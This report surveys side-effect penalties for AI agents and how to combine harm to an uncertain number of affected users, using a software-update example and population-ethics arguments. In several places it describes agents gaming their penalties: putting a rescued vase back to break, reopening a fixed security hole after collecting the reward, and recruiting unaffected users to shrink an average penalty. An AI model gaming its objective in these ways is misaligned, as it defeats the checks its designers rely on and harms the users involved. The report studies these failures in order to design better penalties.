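# Side-effect penalties when the number of agents affected is uncertain

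## What side-effect penalties measure and how they add up harm across agents

A side-effect penalty is a term that an AI agent's designer subtracts from its objective for harm or disruption outside its task. Designers want one because objectives leave things out. For example, a robot that earns points only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that writing a separate rule for each kind of disruption, such as breaking vases or lamps, takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex environments. Much of the research is therefore on general penalties that also cover disruptions nobody listed.

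When side effects fall on several other agents, human or artificial, the penalty has to combine the harms into one number, most obviously by adding or averaging them. The choice matters little if the agent knows how many others there are, because the average is the total divided by a known constant, which the designer can absorb into the penalty's weight. If the agent doesn't know, the designer can't make this adjustment, and the two rules can lead to opposite actions. Few authors have addressed this problem directly, but work on AI penalties, population ethics, decision theory and risk analysis covers parts of it.

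### A software update with an unknown number of users

Suppose an AI agent maintains a small open-source software package and has to make one function faster. A quick fix would change the format of the function's output and break every program that relies on the old format. A slower fix would keep the format but take an extra day. The agent doesn't know how many people use the package. Its author may be the only user, or a popular tool may install it on thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of it.

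The case is mild and close to current practice. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a developer's coding assistant whose infrastructure changes break other developers' workflows. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of what agents do, lists code deployment among "side-effect-bearing" actions. An action is side-effect-bearing if it changes the likely course of some designated outside system, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change. Publishing the quick fix qualifies because the agent can withdraw the release but can't restore the time a user spent hunting for the fault. It qualifies whether the package has one user or a million, so the definition doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

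Penalties of this sort change how current agents behave. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on language models could grant favours that damaged an absent team's work. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the rate at which agents granted favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. If the damage figures are shares of the favours granted, harmful favours fell from about 34 per hundred opportunities to about 17. Granting fewer but equally risky favours would have reduced the number only to about 31, so most of the improvement came from granting safer ones. However, this measure counts a favour that disrupts two people the same as one that disrupts fifty.

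### Task, baseline and penalty

Most work on side effects uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that follows each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy's value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows that policy, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one.

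Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general form of a penalised objective as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact on the rest of the world, and μ sets how much task success a unit of impact costs. They put a ceiling on u and none on R, so that no amount of task success can pay for an arbitrarily large impact.

Measuring an agent's impact requires a baseline, a course of events to compare with what happens when the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To keep that world from having probability zero, they imagine the start signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of interruption. Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines and found that some lead to odd behaviour. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. An agent that has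 to keep the world close to its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't uneat it. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have smashed it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match. Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step.

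Both faults also apply to software. If the penalty compares outcomes with the starting state, a maintenance agent would have reason to block other developers' irreversible changes. If it compares them with a world without the agent's work, the agent might close a security hole, collect the reward and reopen the hole. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize an agent for failing to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions, which matters for updates because users install them days or weeks later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens its front door to go to the shop, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent it. Similarly, an agent that had already published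 the quick fix would have no reason to issue a correction before most users upgraded.

### Existing measures add or average over states and goals

Besides a baseline for comparison, R needs a rule for combining many changes into one figure. In one version, Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and define R as the largest change the AI causes in the probability of any combination of values. In another, R is the largest change in the expected value of any utility function in a large set. If each utility function belonged to one user of the package, this maximum would be the same for one broken program as for a thousand equally broken ones.

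Krakovna and colleagues saw a similar defect in penalties on irreversibility. If R records only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, it reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. They proposed relative reachability to fix this. For every possible state s, it measures the drop in the agent's ability to reach s compared with the baseline, counts gains as zero, and averages over all states.

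That average does depend on the number of things broken, but when those things are people's programs, each additional one adds less to the penalty than the last. The following calculation, which isn't in the paper, illustrates this. Suppose the package has n users, each with a program that works or doesn't, and the agent can break any program but repair none. There are 2ⁿ possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every program works. After it breaks K programs, it can reach only the states in which those K stay broken, a fraction 2⁻ᴷ of the total. Ignoring discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᴷ, which is 0.5 for one broken program, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. Breaking ten thousand programs instead of ten therefore adds less than 0.001 to the penalty.

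*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which uses goals in place of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one, the method computes the absolute difference between how well the agent could do at that goal after its action and how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences divided by a scaling term, because the size of the values is arbitrary. The scaling term can be either the penalty of some mild reference action or the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals when it does nothing.

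The divisor Turner and colleagues chose to deal with arbitrary units also determines whether their penalty reflects the number of users harmed or the share. If the agent has one auxiliary goal for each of n users, "this user's program runs", and it breaks K programs, the raw sum is K units. Dividing by the total ability to achieve the goals gives K/n, the share of users harmed. Dividing by the penalty for a reference action that breaks exactly one program gives K. Their experiments divided by total ability. The later paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) divides by the number of auxiliary functions, which makes the penalty an average.

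In the later experiments, set in a grid-based game called SafeLife, the penalty used only one auxiliary function, so there was nothing to average over, yet it worked surprisingly well. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the penalised agent earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalised one and caused 39% of its side effects. The paper's tentative explanation is that destructive actions lower the attainable value of most goals together, so a penalty based on almost any one goal will detect the damage. The side-effect score used for evaluation did count damage, rising by about four points for each disturbed pattern of cells. A penalty based on one goal can therefore detect harm well, but it won't measure how many users' programs have failed unless the goal itself includes a count.

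### The considerate agent

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both track what the acting agent itself could still achieve. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents' prospects into the reward instead. Their setting is a single learning agent in an environment that others use after it has finished, like a kitchen that students share. The others follow fixed policies. What they want is uncertain, and the acting agent represents this by a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. At every step it receives α₁ times its own reward. If the step leads to a terminal state s′, it also receives γ·α₂·F, where F scores that state for the others. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients", and with α₂ = 0 the agent is indifferent to everyone else. The paper gives three versions of F:

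- expected return: F = Σ P(V)·V(s′)
- worst case: F = the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- negative change only: F = Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state

If α₁ = 1 and the discount is ignored, this is the general form with μ = α₂ and R = −F. The version for negative change uses the starting state as its baseline and gives no credit for improving anyone's position. A separate formula gives each agent i its own coefficient αᵢ and its own distribution over value functions, then sums the results: Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′).

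The kitchen experiments compared the expected-return version with an agent that had its original reward and with a method modelled on the future-task approach, in which the agent imagines that it will be the next user. Each pair in the table gives the extra steps that the acting agent and the next agent needed, compared with starting fresh. An entry of ∞ means the next agent could not do its task.

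| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Agent imagines itself as next user | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate agent | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad the agent has to shut the fridge to keep the remaining ingredients from spoiling, and in Cookies it can switch on the oven for its successor. In both scenarios, it is enough for the agent to imagine itself as the next user. In Peanut the next cook has an allergy that the first doesn't share, and only the considerate agent takes the two steps needed to disinfect the kitchen. In Salt a tall agent that thinks only of itself puts the shaker on the top shelf, where its shorter successor needs an extra step to get it. These scenarios show that other agents' abilities matter. But each has exactly one successor, whose value function the acting agent knows for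 certain, so they offer no evidence about cases where the number of affected agents is unknown.

Several agents appear in an example with a doll. Six agents, one of them the learner, want to play with it, and each enters from a different place. With a uniform distribution over the six value functions, the expected-return rule has the learner leave the doll as near as possible to the majority. The worst-case rule puts it where the furthest agent has the shortest walk. The rule for negative change leaves it where it was, since any move would set agent 6 back. (Without any of these terms, the learner walks off with the doll.)

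In the doll example, six agents exist and each gets a weight of 1/6. Elsewhere in the paper, the same kind of weight represents uncertainty about which agent will be affected. Five agents may need a key to a mail room, and each gets a probability of 1/5 because any of them might come for a package. The probabilities sum to one in both cases, and the arithmetic is identical. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they "don't have to commit to how many agents there are". A value function may belong to a separate agent, represent one hypothesis about a single agent, or already combine the interests of many.

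The difficulty in the software update example comes entirely from this freedom. Suppose the agent works with six equally weighted value functions, and the quick fix lowers one of them by h. F then falls by h/6, but the harm depends on how many users there are. If there are six users and one loses h, the total harm is h. If there is a single user with a one-in-six chance of relying on the old output format, the expected harm is h/6. If there are 6,000 users in six equal groups, one of which relies on the old format, the total harm is 1,000h.

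The formula with separately indexed agents does distinguish these situations. With the same coefficient α for everyone, the penalty is αh for the six users, αh/6 for the lone one and 1,000αh for the six thousand. But the formula requires a list of the agents. A designer could extend it to unknown numbers by listing every possible user and including the chance that each one doesn't use the package and so loses nothing. Ten thousand candidates, each with a 1% chance of being a user whom the fix harms, would then give an expected total of 100h. This extension isn't in the paper. The list would have to be long enough for the largest user base that the agent considers possible.

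Alternatively, the designer can keep the unindexed formula and account for the number of agents in the value functions. If each V stands for the summed interests of everyone in one possible state of the world, F yields an expected-total penalty, the probability-weighted sum of harm over all the agents it takes into account. If each V stands for the average of their interests, F yields an expected-average penalty, the average harm in each possible state weighted by that state's probability. The formalism gives no reason to prefer one penalty over the other.

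Summing harm across agents also changes how strongly the penalty affects the learner's behavior. In the mail-room example, the learner with α₂ = 1 stores the key in the nearest room, which only two of the five agents can enter. With α₂ = 5 it walks to a room open to four of them, and with α₂ = 25 it goes to the distant common area that all five can use. Under a sum, 25 identical users with a coefficient of 1 have the same effect as one user with a coefficient of 25, so an agent that overestimates how many users it has behaves as if its coefficient were too high. When Alamdari and colleagues raised α₂ in another environment until the learner was hauling extra materials for its successor, the average reward of the two fell.

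Two further problems get worse as the number of agents grows. The first is that agents' rewards may lie on very different scales. The paper suggests correcting for this through the caring coefficients, but that is hard to do when thousands of the agents are anonymous. The second is that, once agents are treated individually, their rewards can be combined by rules other than addition. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) defined a reward that depends only on the agent who would end up worst off, so it doesn't matter how many agents share that outcome.

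### What has followed since 2022

The same group returned to this idea in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which argues that considering others' future wellbeing and agency can serve diverse values. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* addresses cases where an assistant doesn't know what a bystander wants. It measures how much the assistant's policy reduces the bystander's empowerment, meaning their control over the environment.

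*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) gives the most explicit treatment of aggregation. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI system that aims to increase people's power instead of pursuing goals of its own. For each person h, they compute Xₕ, roughly the number of goals that the person could reliably reach if they chose to. Uncertain routes to a goal count for less. With their preferred setting for inequality aversion, the system's momentary score is −(Σₕ 1/Xₕ)^η, where η = 1.1 in their simulation. Because the score sums 1/Xₕ over people, losing an option lowers it more when the person has few options. Taking away one of a person's last two options lowers the score as much as taking one option out of twenty from each of 190 people.

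Heitzig and Potham chose the curvature partly so that no gain to one other person, however large, could make up for someone losing their last binary choice. This guarantee covers only one beneficiary at a time, so gains to several people can together outweigh the loss. Taking one person from two options to one raises the sum by 0.5, while taking two other people from two options to five lowers it by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total.

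Heitzig and Potham also require "independence of unconcerned agents", which means that people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Their formula satisfies this when the outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, the exponent η weakens it a little, because η makes the system averse to spread in the sum, and that aversion fades as the contribution of unaffected people grows. More important for the software case, they take the set of humans as given. If the set could vary, every additional person would add a positive term to the sum and lower the score, however powerful that person was. They acknowledge that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, might cause trouble in very large contexts. Their simulation had one robot and one human behind a locked door. The robot learned to fetch the key and clear the way in all five runs, but with only one human, the simulation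 did not test how the score adds up across people.

The measures respond differently when the number of users of the package and the number whose programs break both double. The table shows the effect on each penalty, assuming the designer assigns one goal or value function per user where the method leaves that open. The results are calculations for this case and don't appear in the papers.

| Measure | How it combines changes | Effect of doubling |
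|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein, utility functions | largest change | none |
| Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability | average over states | rises towards a ceiling of 1 |
| Krakovna and colleagues, future tasks | average over possible tasks | rises towards a ceiling |
| Turner and colleagues, total-ability scale | sum divided by a sum | none |
| Turner and colleagues, fixed reference action | sum in units of that action | doubles |
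| Turner and colleagues, SafeLife version | average over goals | none |
| Alamdari and colleagues, expected return | probability-weighted average | none |
| Alamdari and colleagues, indexed agents | sum over agents | doubles |
| Heitzig and Potham | sum over people, to the power 1.1 | grows about 2.1-fold |

Work from 2026 has focused more on how strong the penalty should be than on what it adds up. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight during operation to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This rate is again based on a count of events, and the chosen scoring function determines whether a bad release that harms ten thousand people counts as one undesirable outcome or ten thousand.

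Developers also guide deployed models in prose. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says that humanity needn't get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does need to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". This standard is similar to the reachability measures because it concerns whether harm is permanent. That alone wouldn't be enough to decide what to do about the update, because an agent that regards lost working days as irrecoverable still needs to estimate how many people will lose them.

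### Reach, population and who counts

"How many people use the package?" combines questions that the formulas treat differently. One is how many people the quick fix harms, a number called the reach, K, in this report. K can be much smaller than the number of users, since a package may have 100,000 users of whom five call the function in question. If everyone harmed loses the same amount, an expected-total penalty depends only on that amount and the expected value of K.

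The counted population, N, is everyone who uses the package, harmed or not. Averaging the harm requires N, since ten broken programs are half of twenty but a thousandth of ten thousand. The users whom the choice doesn't affect form a background population, which numbers N − K if the slow fix harms nobody. An agent that averages has to estimate how many of these users there are, even though they lose nothing either way.

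Both numbers are facts about the world, so an agent with better records could narrow them down. But better records would not show which candidates to count. An automated build job that fails overnight may or may not be a victim in its own right, and the same is true of an AI agent that relies on the package or a developer who will first install it next year. One can assign probabilities to the answers, but these would express uncertainty about what matters rather than about what happened.

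The choice of which agents to count can affect the result more than anything else. Suppose the quick fix breaks the programs of 10 out of 100 human users, and 900 automated jobs also run the package but don't call the changed function. The total is 10 broken programs whether or not the jobs are counted, but counting them lowers the average from 10% to 1%.

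## Expected total and expected average harm, and when they disagree

To score an update, an agent that doesn't know how many users a package has must combine the harm across users and weight it by probability. The order of these steps makes no difference if the agent totals the harm, but if it averages the harm, the order can change which update it publishes.

Suppose the agent gives a probability to each possible state of the world, where a state fixes who uses the package and what the update does to them. In any one state, the update does total harm T to a counted population of N users, so the average harm is A = T/N. If E[ ] stands for the probability-weighted sum over states, the agent can use any of three penalties:

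- expected total: E[T]
- expected average: E[A], which is E[T/N]
- ratio: E[T]/E[N], the expected total harm divided by the expected population

All three have counterparts in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, define one rule that maximises expected total welfare and another that maximises expected average welfare. Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, call the averaging rule "ex-post" because it takes the average within each state before applying the probabilities. This makes it compatible with expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, but it can favour an option that is worse for everyone affected. Gustafsson and Spears contrast it with an ex-ante average, which averages,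 over all possible people, each person's expected welfare given that they exist.

These philosophers rank outcomes by welfare, while a side-effect penalty counts losses from a baseline. If an update doesn't change who exists and makes nobody better off, A is the fall in average welfare. If some users gain, a penalty that gives no credit for gains is larger than that fall. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) shows that under a rule that minimises expected total harm, nobody should have a child, because there is always some chance that the child will have a bad life, and the much larger chance of a good one counts for nothing. A penalised agent will similarly do nothing unless its task score is large enough to outweigh small risks.

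Thomas also notes that total expected harm equals expected total harm. An agent with a list of possible users can therefore calculate the expected total without estimating N.

### One user or ninety-nine

The following example and the derivations from it don't come from the cited works. Suppose a package is equally likely to have one user, its author, or 99 users. The agent can publish one of two updates that complete its task equally well. Update X drops support for an old configuration file. An author working alone still uses that file and would lose a day, but if there are 99 users, they have all moved to a newer one. Update Y changes a function for sharing data between users. Each of the 99 users would lose half a day, but an author working alone never calls that function.

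| Update | Total harm if 1 user | Total harm if 99 users | Expected total | Expected average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0 | 49.5 | 24.75 | 0.25 | 0.495 |

An agent that minimises expected total harm publishes X, and one that minimises expected average harm publishes Y. The averaging agent accepts almost fifty times as much expected total harm because it divides the total loss by 99 when 99 users lose a day, but only by one when a lone author does.

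The two penalties recommend different updates whenever p, the probability that the author is the only user, is between a third and about 98%, not just at even odds. The expected totals are p for X and 49.5(1 − p) for Y, so X has the lower total until p reaches about 98%. The expected averages are p for X and 0.5(1 − p) for Y, so X has the lower average only while p is below a third.

A short derivation shows where the difference comes from. In every state T = A·N, so E[T] = E[A·N]. The covariance of two quantities is the expectation of their product minus the product of their expectations. Applying this to A and N and rearranging gives

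E[T] = E[A]·E[N] + Cov(A, N)

The expected total would equal E[A]·E[N] if the average harm were uncorrelated with the number of users. The covariance raises the total above this product if users tend to lose more when there are many of them, and lowers it if they tend to lose more when there are few.

In the example, the expected number of users is 50. For X, E[A]·E[N] is 0.5 × 50 = 25, and the covariance is −24.5 because the harm occurs only when the population is small, so the expected total harm is 0.5. For Y, the product is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 and the covariance is +12.25, so the expected total harm is 24.75. The expected average leaves out the covariance, which is large enough here to reverse the ranking.

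Statisticians use the same identity to find the bias in estimated ratios. A ratio estimated by dividing one survey estimate by another, such as income per household, is usually biased. *On the Bias and Mean Square Error of the Ratio of Two Biased Estimators* (Wiedenhofer, Bearman and Martin, 1972) derives the exact bias from the covariance between the estimated ratio and its denominator.

When the possible populations differ more in size, the small ones can determine the choice almost entirely. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes Ava, who wants to maximise expected average welfare. She assigns a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that only she exists, and otherwise believes that there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. The gift raises the average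 by 10⁻¹² if the others exist. Taking the unit raises the average by one unit if they don't, which is worth 10⁻⁹ in expectation. Ava therefore takes the unit, although she is almost certain that the gift would do a million times more good.

Ignoring very small probabilities would not solve the general problem, because it also arises with probabilities that few people would dismiss. In another of the paper's examples, an agent gives a 1% probability to a universe that will only ever contain 10²⁰ beings and 99% to one that will contain at least 10⁵⁰. After adjusting for probability, the same improvement counts 10²⁸ times more in the smaller universe. According to the paper, however, agents in the larger universe may also be able to help many more beings. If the number they could help grew in proportion to the population, the effect on the average would be the same in both universes, and the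 smaller one would lose its extra weight.

### When the two penalties agree

If every option has the same known N, the two penalties rank the options the same way, since they differ only by a constant factor. Suppose a package has exactly 100 users. One update will certainly break one user's program, and another has a 2% chance of breaking all 100 users' programs. The expected totals are 1 and 2, and the expected averages are 0.01 and 0.02, so both penalties favour the first update. They would still agree if the agent had no idea how many programs either update would break.

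The two penalties also agree when N is uncertain but has the same expected value for every option and no covariance with the average harm. This happens when each update breaks a fixed share of programs, such as 10% for one and 20% for another, regardless of the number of users. An agent can therefore be very unsure about the size of the user base without having to choose between the penalties, provided it expects total harm to grow in proportion to it. The penalties disagree on updates X and Y because each update harms users at only one of the two population sizes.

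Total and average harm can disagree even without uncertainty if the options lead to different populations. Suppose an agent can release an update to a test group of 10 users, where it will break 2 programs, or to 1,000 users, where it will break 50. The small release has the lower total, but the large one has the lower average, at 0.05 broken programs per user instead of 0.2. An agent penalized for average harm could also lower its penalty by recruiting users whom the update doesn't affect.

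The designer can remove this incentive by counting only the users who would exist under the baseline, but must then decide how to treat newcomers whom the update harms. Leaving them out ignores real harm, while adding their losses to T without counting them in N means the result is no longer an average.

### The ratio of expected harm to expected population

The ratio may look like a compromise between the other two penalties. Dividing the identity by E[N] shows how it differs from the expected average:

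E[T]/E[N] = E[A] + Cov(A, N)/E[N]

The ratio therefore includes the covariance that the expected average leaves out. It is 0.5 − 24.5/50 = 0.01 for X and 0.25 + 12.25/50 = 0.495 for Y.

In the talk *The Multiverse and the Veil*, Thomas argues that anyone who cares about averages should use the ratio under uncertainty, and calls maximising expected average welfare the "naive" view. The argument assumes that two choices should get the same verdict if everyone who might exist in either faces the same prospects. It also assumes that, within each state, it matters how well off people are but not which people they are. Thomas proves that, apart from some technicalities, if a theory satisfies both principles, its recommendations when nothing is uncertain determine its recommendations under uncertainty.

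Applying the result means treating the possible states as branches of a single world and pooling their inhabitants. The 1-or-99 example becomes a world of 100 people. Under X, one of them loses a day, an average loss of 0.01 days. Under Y, 99 of them lose half a day each, an average of 0.495. A person behind a veil of ignorance, equally likely to be any of the 100, would have the same expected losses. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* lists the veil of ignorance among the attractions of averaging, but when the population is uncertain, this version of the veil supports the ratio instead of the expected average.

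The same paper traces the ratio to Thomas's doctoral thesis and gives a strong objection to it, which is that the ratio can favour an option that is certain to produce lower average welfare. In the paper's example, two states are equally likely. The first option produces one person with welfare 10 in the first state and nine people with welfare 20 in the second. The second option produces nine people with welfare 11 in the first state and one person with welfare 21 in the second. The second option has the higher average in both states, but its ratio is only 12, compared with 19 for the first.

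That objection applies only when the options change how many people exist. Most software updates don't, so E[N] is the same for every option and the ratio is the expected total divided by a constant. In that case the ratio can't favour an option whose average harm is higher in every state, but it isn't a compromise either, because it ranks X and Y exactly as the expected total does. The only practical difference is how much a given harm counts against the task score.

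The ex-ante average is close to the ratio here, but an agent using it as a penalty would also have to work out whether users in different hypothetical states were the same person. If the lone author would not be among the 99 users, there are 100 possible users, each of whom exists with probability one half, and the ex-ante averages are again 0.01 and 0.495. If the author would be one of the 99, there are only 99 possible users, and the averages are about 0.005 and 0.497. Gustafsson and Spears also show that the ex-ante average, like the ratio, can favour an option that has the worse average in every state.

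### Averaging over harmed users only

So far, N has included everyone who uses the package. A designer might prefer to count only the users whom an update harms, since they are easier to identify from bug reports and the agent wouldn't have to estimate how many others there are. If each of K users loses the same amount h, the total is hK and the average over those harmed is h, whatever K is. When K is zero, the average is 0/0, which has no value, so the designer has to choose one. If the designer chooses zero, the penalty is

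E[A] = h × P(K ≥ 1)

where P(K ≥ 1) is the probability that the update harms anyone at all. Reach has disappeared from the formula. A 1% chance of breaking a million programs gets the same penalty as a 1% chance of breaking one, and half the penalty of a 2% chance of breaking one.

When harms are unequal, an agent penalized for the average harm per harmed user can lower its penalty by slightly harming more people. If an update makes one user lose ten days, the average is 10 days. If nine other users also lose a day each, the total rises to 19 days but the average falls to 1.9. This average measures how badly a typical victim fares, which may be worth knowing, but it is a poor penalty on its own.

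Averaging over the full counted population also gives 0/0 if the package turns out to have no users. Totals need no special treatment, because a sum over no users is zero. For average harm, zero is the natural convention, since no one is harmed. Using zero for average welfare is more contentious, because it ranks an empty world above one whose inhabitants have slightly bad lives and below one whose inhabitants have slightly good lives.

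The agent could instead leave out the empty states and average over the rest. Suppose a package has no users with probability 90% and ten users with probability 10%, and each user would lose a day to an update. The expected average is 0.1 days under the zero convention and 1 day if the agent leaves out the empty state. This changes the size of the penalty but not the ranking of updates, as long as every update has the same chance of having no users. If the agent averages over harmed users only, leaving out the states where nobody is harmed would be a serious mistake, because it removes the probability of harm from the penalty. A one-in-a-million chance of breaking a program would then count as much as a certainty of breaking it.

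### Uncertain reach with a fixed background population

Another possibility is that the agent knows how many users an update will leave alone but not how many it will harm. For example, a package might have 100 registered users, none of whom calls the function in question, and an unknown number of unregistered users who all do. With a background population of B, the average harm is

A = hK/(B + K)

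Each additional harmed user raises this average by less than the one before, because that user also increases the denominator, so the average is a concave function of K. With B = 100 and h = 1, it rises from 0 to 0.5 as K goes from 0 to 100, but only from 0.5 to 0.67 as K goes from 100 to 200.

By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the expected input. So an update with uncertain reach can't have a higher expected average harm than an update with the same expected reach but no uncertainty. The table gives the results for B = 100 and h = 1.

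| What the update does | Expected total | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| harms 100 users for certain | 100 | 0.5 |
| has a 50% chance of harming 200 | 100 | 0.33 |
| has a 1% chance of harming 10,000 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| harms 2 users for certain | 2 | 0.0196 |

The first three updates have the same expected total harm, but their expected averages differ by a factor of up to fifty. An agent minimising the expected average would choose a 1% chance of harming 10,000 users over harming two users for certain. Most designers would want a penalty to discourage rare disasters at least as strongly as certain harm of the same expected size, but a penalty on the expected average discourages them less.

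The effect shrinks when the background population is much larger than any plausible reach. With a million unaffected users, harming 100 for certain gives an expected average of about 0.000100, and a 1% chance of harming 10,000 gives about 0.000099, a difference of 1%. The effect vanishes if the total number of users is fixed, because every user harmed is then one fewer unaffected, and A is hK/N. The effect therefore depends on whether learning of another victim also raises the agent's estimate of the total number of users.

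### Reasons for using each penalty

The main reason to use a total is that it reflects scale. Breaking twice as many programs doubles the penalty, and users unaffected by the update don't change the penalty. Tarsney and Thomas (2024, *Ergo*) point out that under an average, one improvement can count for less than another even when it affects vastly more individuals. The same is true of harms.

The usual reasons for averaging in population ethics apply only partly to side-effect penalties. Philosophers value averages partly because totals lead to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very well off. A total penalty similarly treats wasting a minute of each of a million users' time as worse than destroying eight years of one user's work, which is 960,000 minutes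 at 250 eight-hour days a year. But if the same users exist either way and the agent knows how many there are, an average penalty gives the same ranking. Averaging avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by dividing the larger population's total by a larger number, and here it divides both totals by the same number.

In AI design, the better argument for averages is practical. Averaging keeps penalties on a common scale across environments, which is why Turner and colleagues divided their penalty, and an average can't exceed the largest harm to any one user. A designer can then tune the penalty's weight in a small test and keep that weight when the agent moves to a larger setting.

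Whether that is desirable depends on what the designer wants to hold constant. Suppose a task is worth 5 points and the designer tests the agent with ten users, each of whom loses a day if their program breaks. A total penalty of 1 point per lost day and an average penalty with a weight of 10 then give the same result: the agent does the task if it expects to break fewer than five programs. If the designer then deploys the agent on a package known to have 10,000 users, the total penalty keeps the limit at five, so the agent will abandon a useful update over a 0.05% chance of breaking every program. Under the average penalty, the agent will go ahead if it expects to break fewer than 5,000.

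## Why an average penalty can choose what is worse for everyone affected

Gustafsson and Spears show that an average penalty can favor the option that is worse for everyone affected, even when the choice affects only one person. So a designer who accepts that the penalty allows more harm in a larger population still cannot rely on it to protect the people whom a choice affects.

### Ann and Bob

Their example has two equally likely states. Ann exists only in state 1, where her welfare is 1 under either option. Bob exists in both states. Option A gives him 1 in state 1 and 7 in state 2, while option B gives him 9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. B is better for Bob, because both options give him an even chance of 1, but his other possible outcome is 9 under B and only 7 under A. But expected average welfare is higher under A, at 4 compared with 3.

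Subtracting every welfare level from 9, the highest in the example, restates the example in terms of harm. (This restatement and the later calculations about software users don't come from the cited papers.) Ann and Bob could then be users of a software package, with each number showing how many hours a user loses to an update. Ann has adopted the package only in state 1, and the agent doesn't know whether she has.

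| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average harm | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 8, Bob 8 | Bob 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B | Ann 8, Bob 0 | Bob 8 | 6 | 8 |

An agent that minimises expected total harm chooses B, but one that minimises expected average harm chooses A, even though A is worse for Bob and no better for Ann.

This happens because the average divides Bob's loss by two if Ann uses the package (state 1) and by one if she doesn't (state 2). An hour that Bob loses in state 2 therefore counts twice as much as one he loses in state 1. The averaging agent makes the same choice as one that adds up harm but mistakenly believes state 2 is twice as likely as state 1.

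The distortion grows with the difference in population. Suppose 99 other people use the package in state 1, and neither of two updates harms them. With the first update, Bob loses 50 hours in state 1 and nothing in state 2. With the second, he loses nothing in state 1 and one hour in state 2. The expected average losses are 0.25 and 0.5 hours, so the averaging agent chooses the first update, giving Bob an even chance of losing 50 hours when it could have given him an even chance of losing one.

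Such cases arise only if Bob's loss depends on how many other people use the package. If his chance of losing any given amount is the same in both states, the average penalty ranks the updates by his expected loss, as he might wish. But his loss can plausibly depend on the number of other users. For example, a change to a data-sharing function harms Bob only if he has someone to share data with.

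The averaging agent can choose A even when B is better for both people. Gustafsson and Spears note that A would still have the higher expected average welfare if B raised Ann's welfare from 1 to 2. In the harm version, an agent using the average penalty would choose A even if B cut Ann's loss from 8 hours to just over 4.

### Whether a designer has to accept the Pareto principle

Pareto principles say, roughly, that an option is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. They are harder to state when some people might not exist. Gustafsson and Spears count a person as affected by a choice if, in at least one state, it changes either the person's welfare or whether the person exists. Their principle says that option X is better than option Y if two conditions hold:

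- The choice doesn't affect anyone who exists in some states but not in others.
- For each person whom the choice does affect, X stochastically dominates Y. This means that X gives the person at least as good a chance of reaching every level of welfare, and a better chance of reaching some level.

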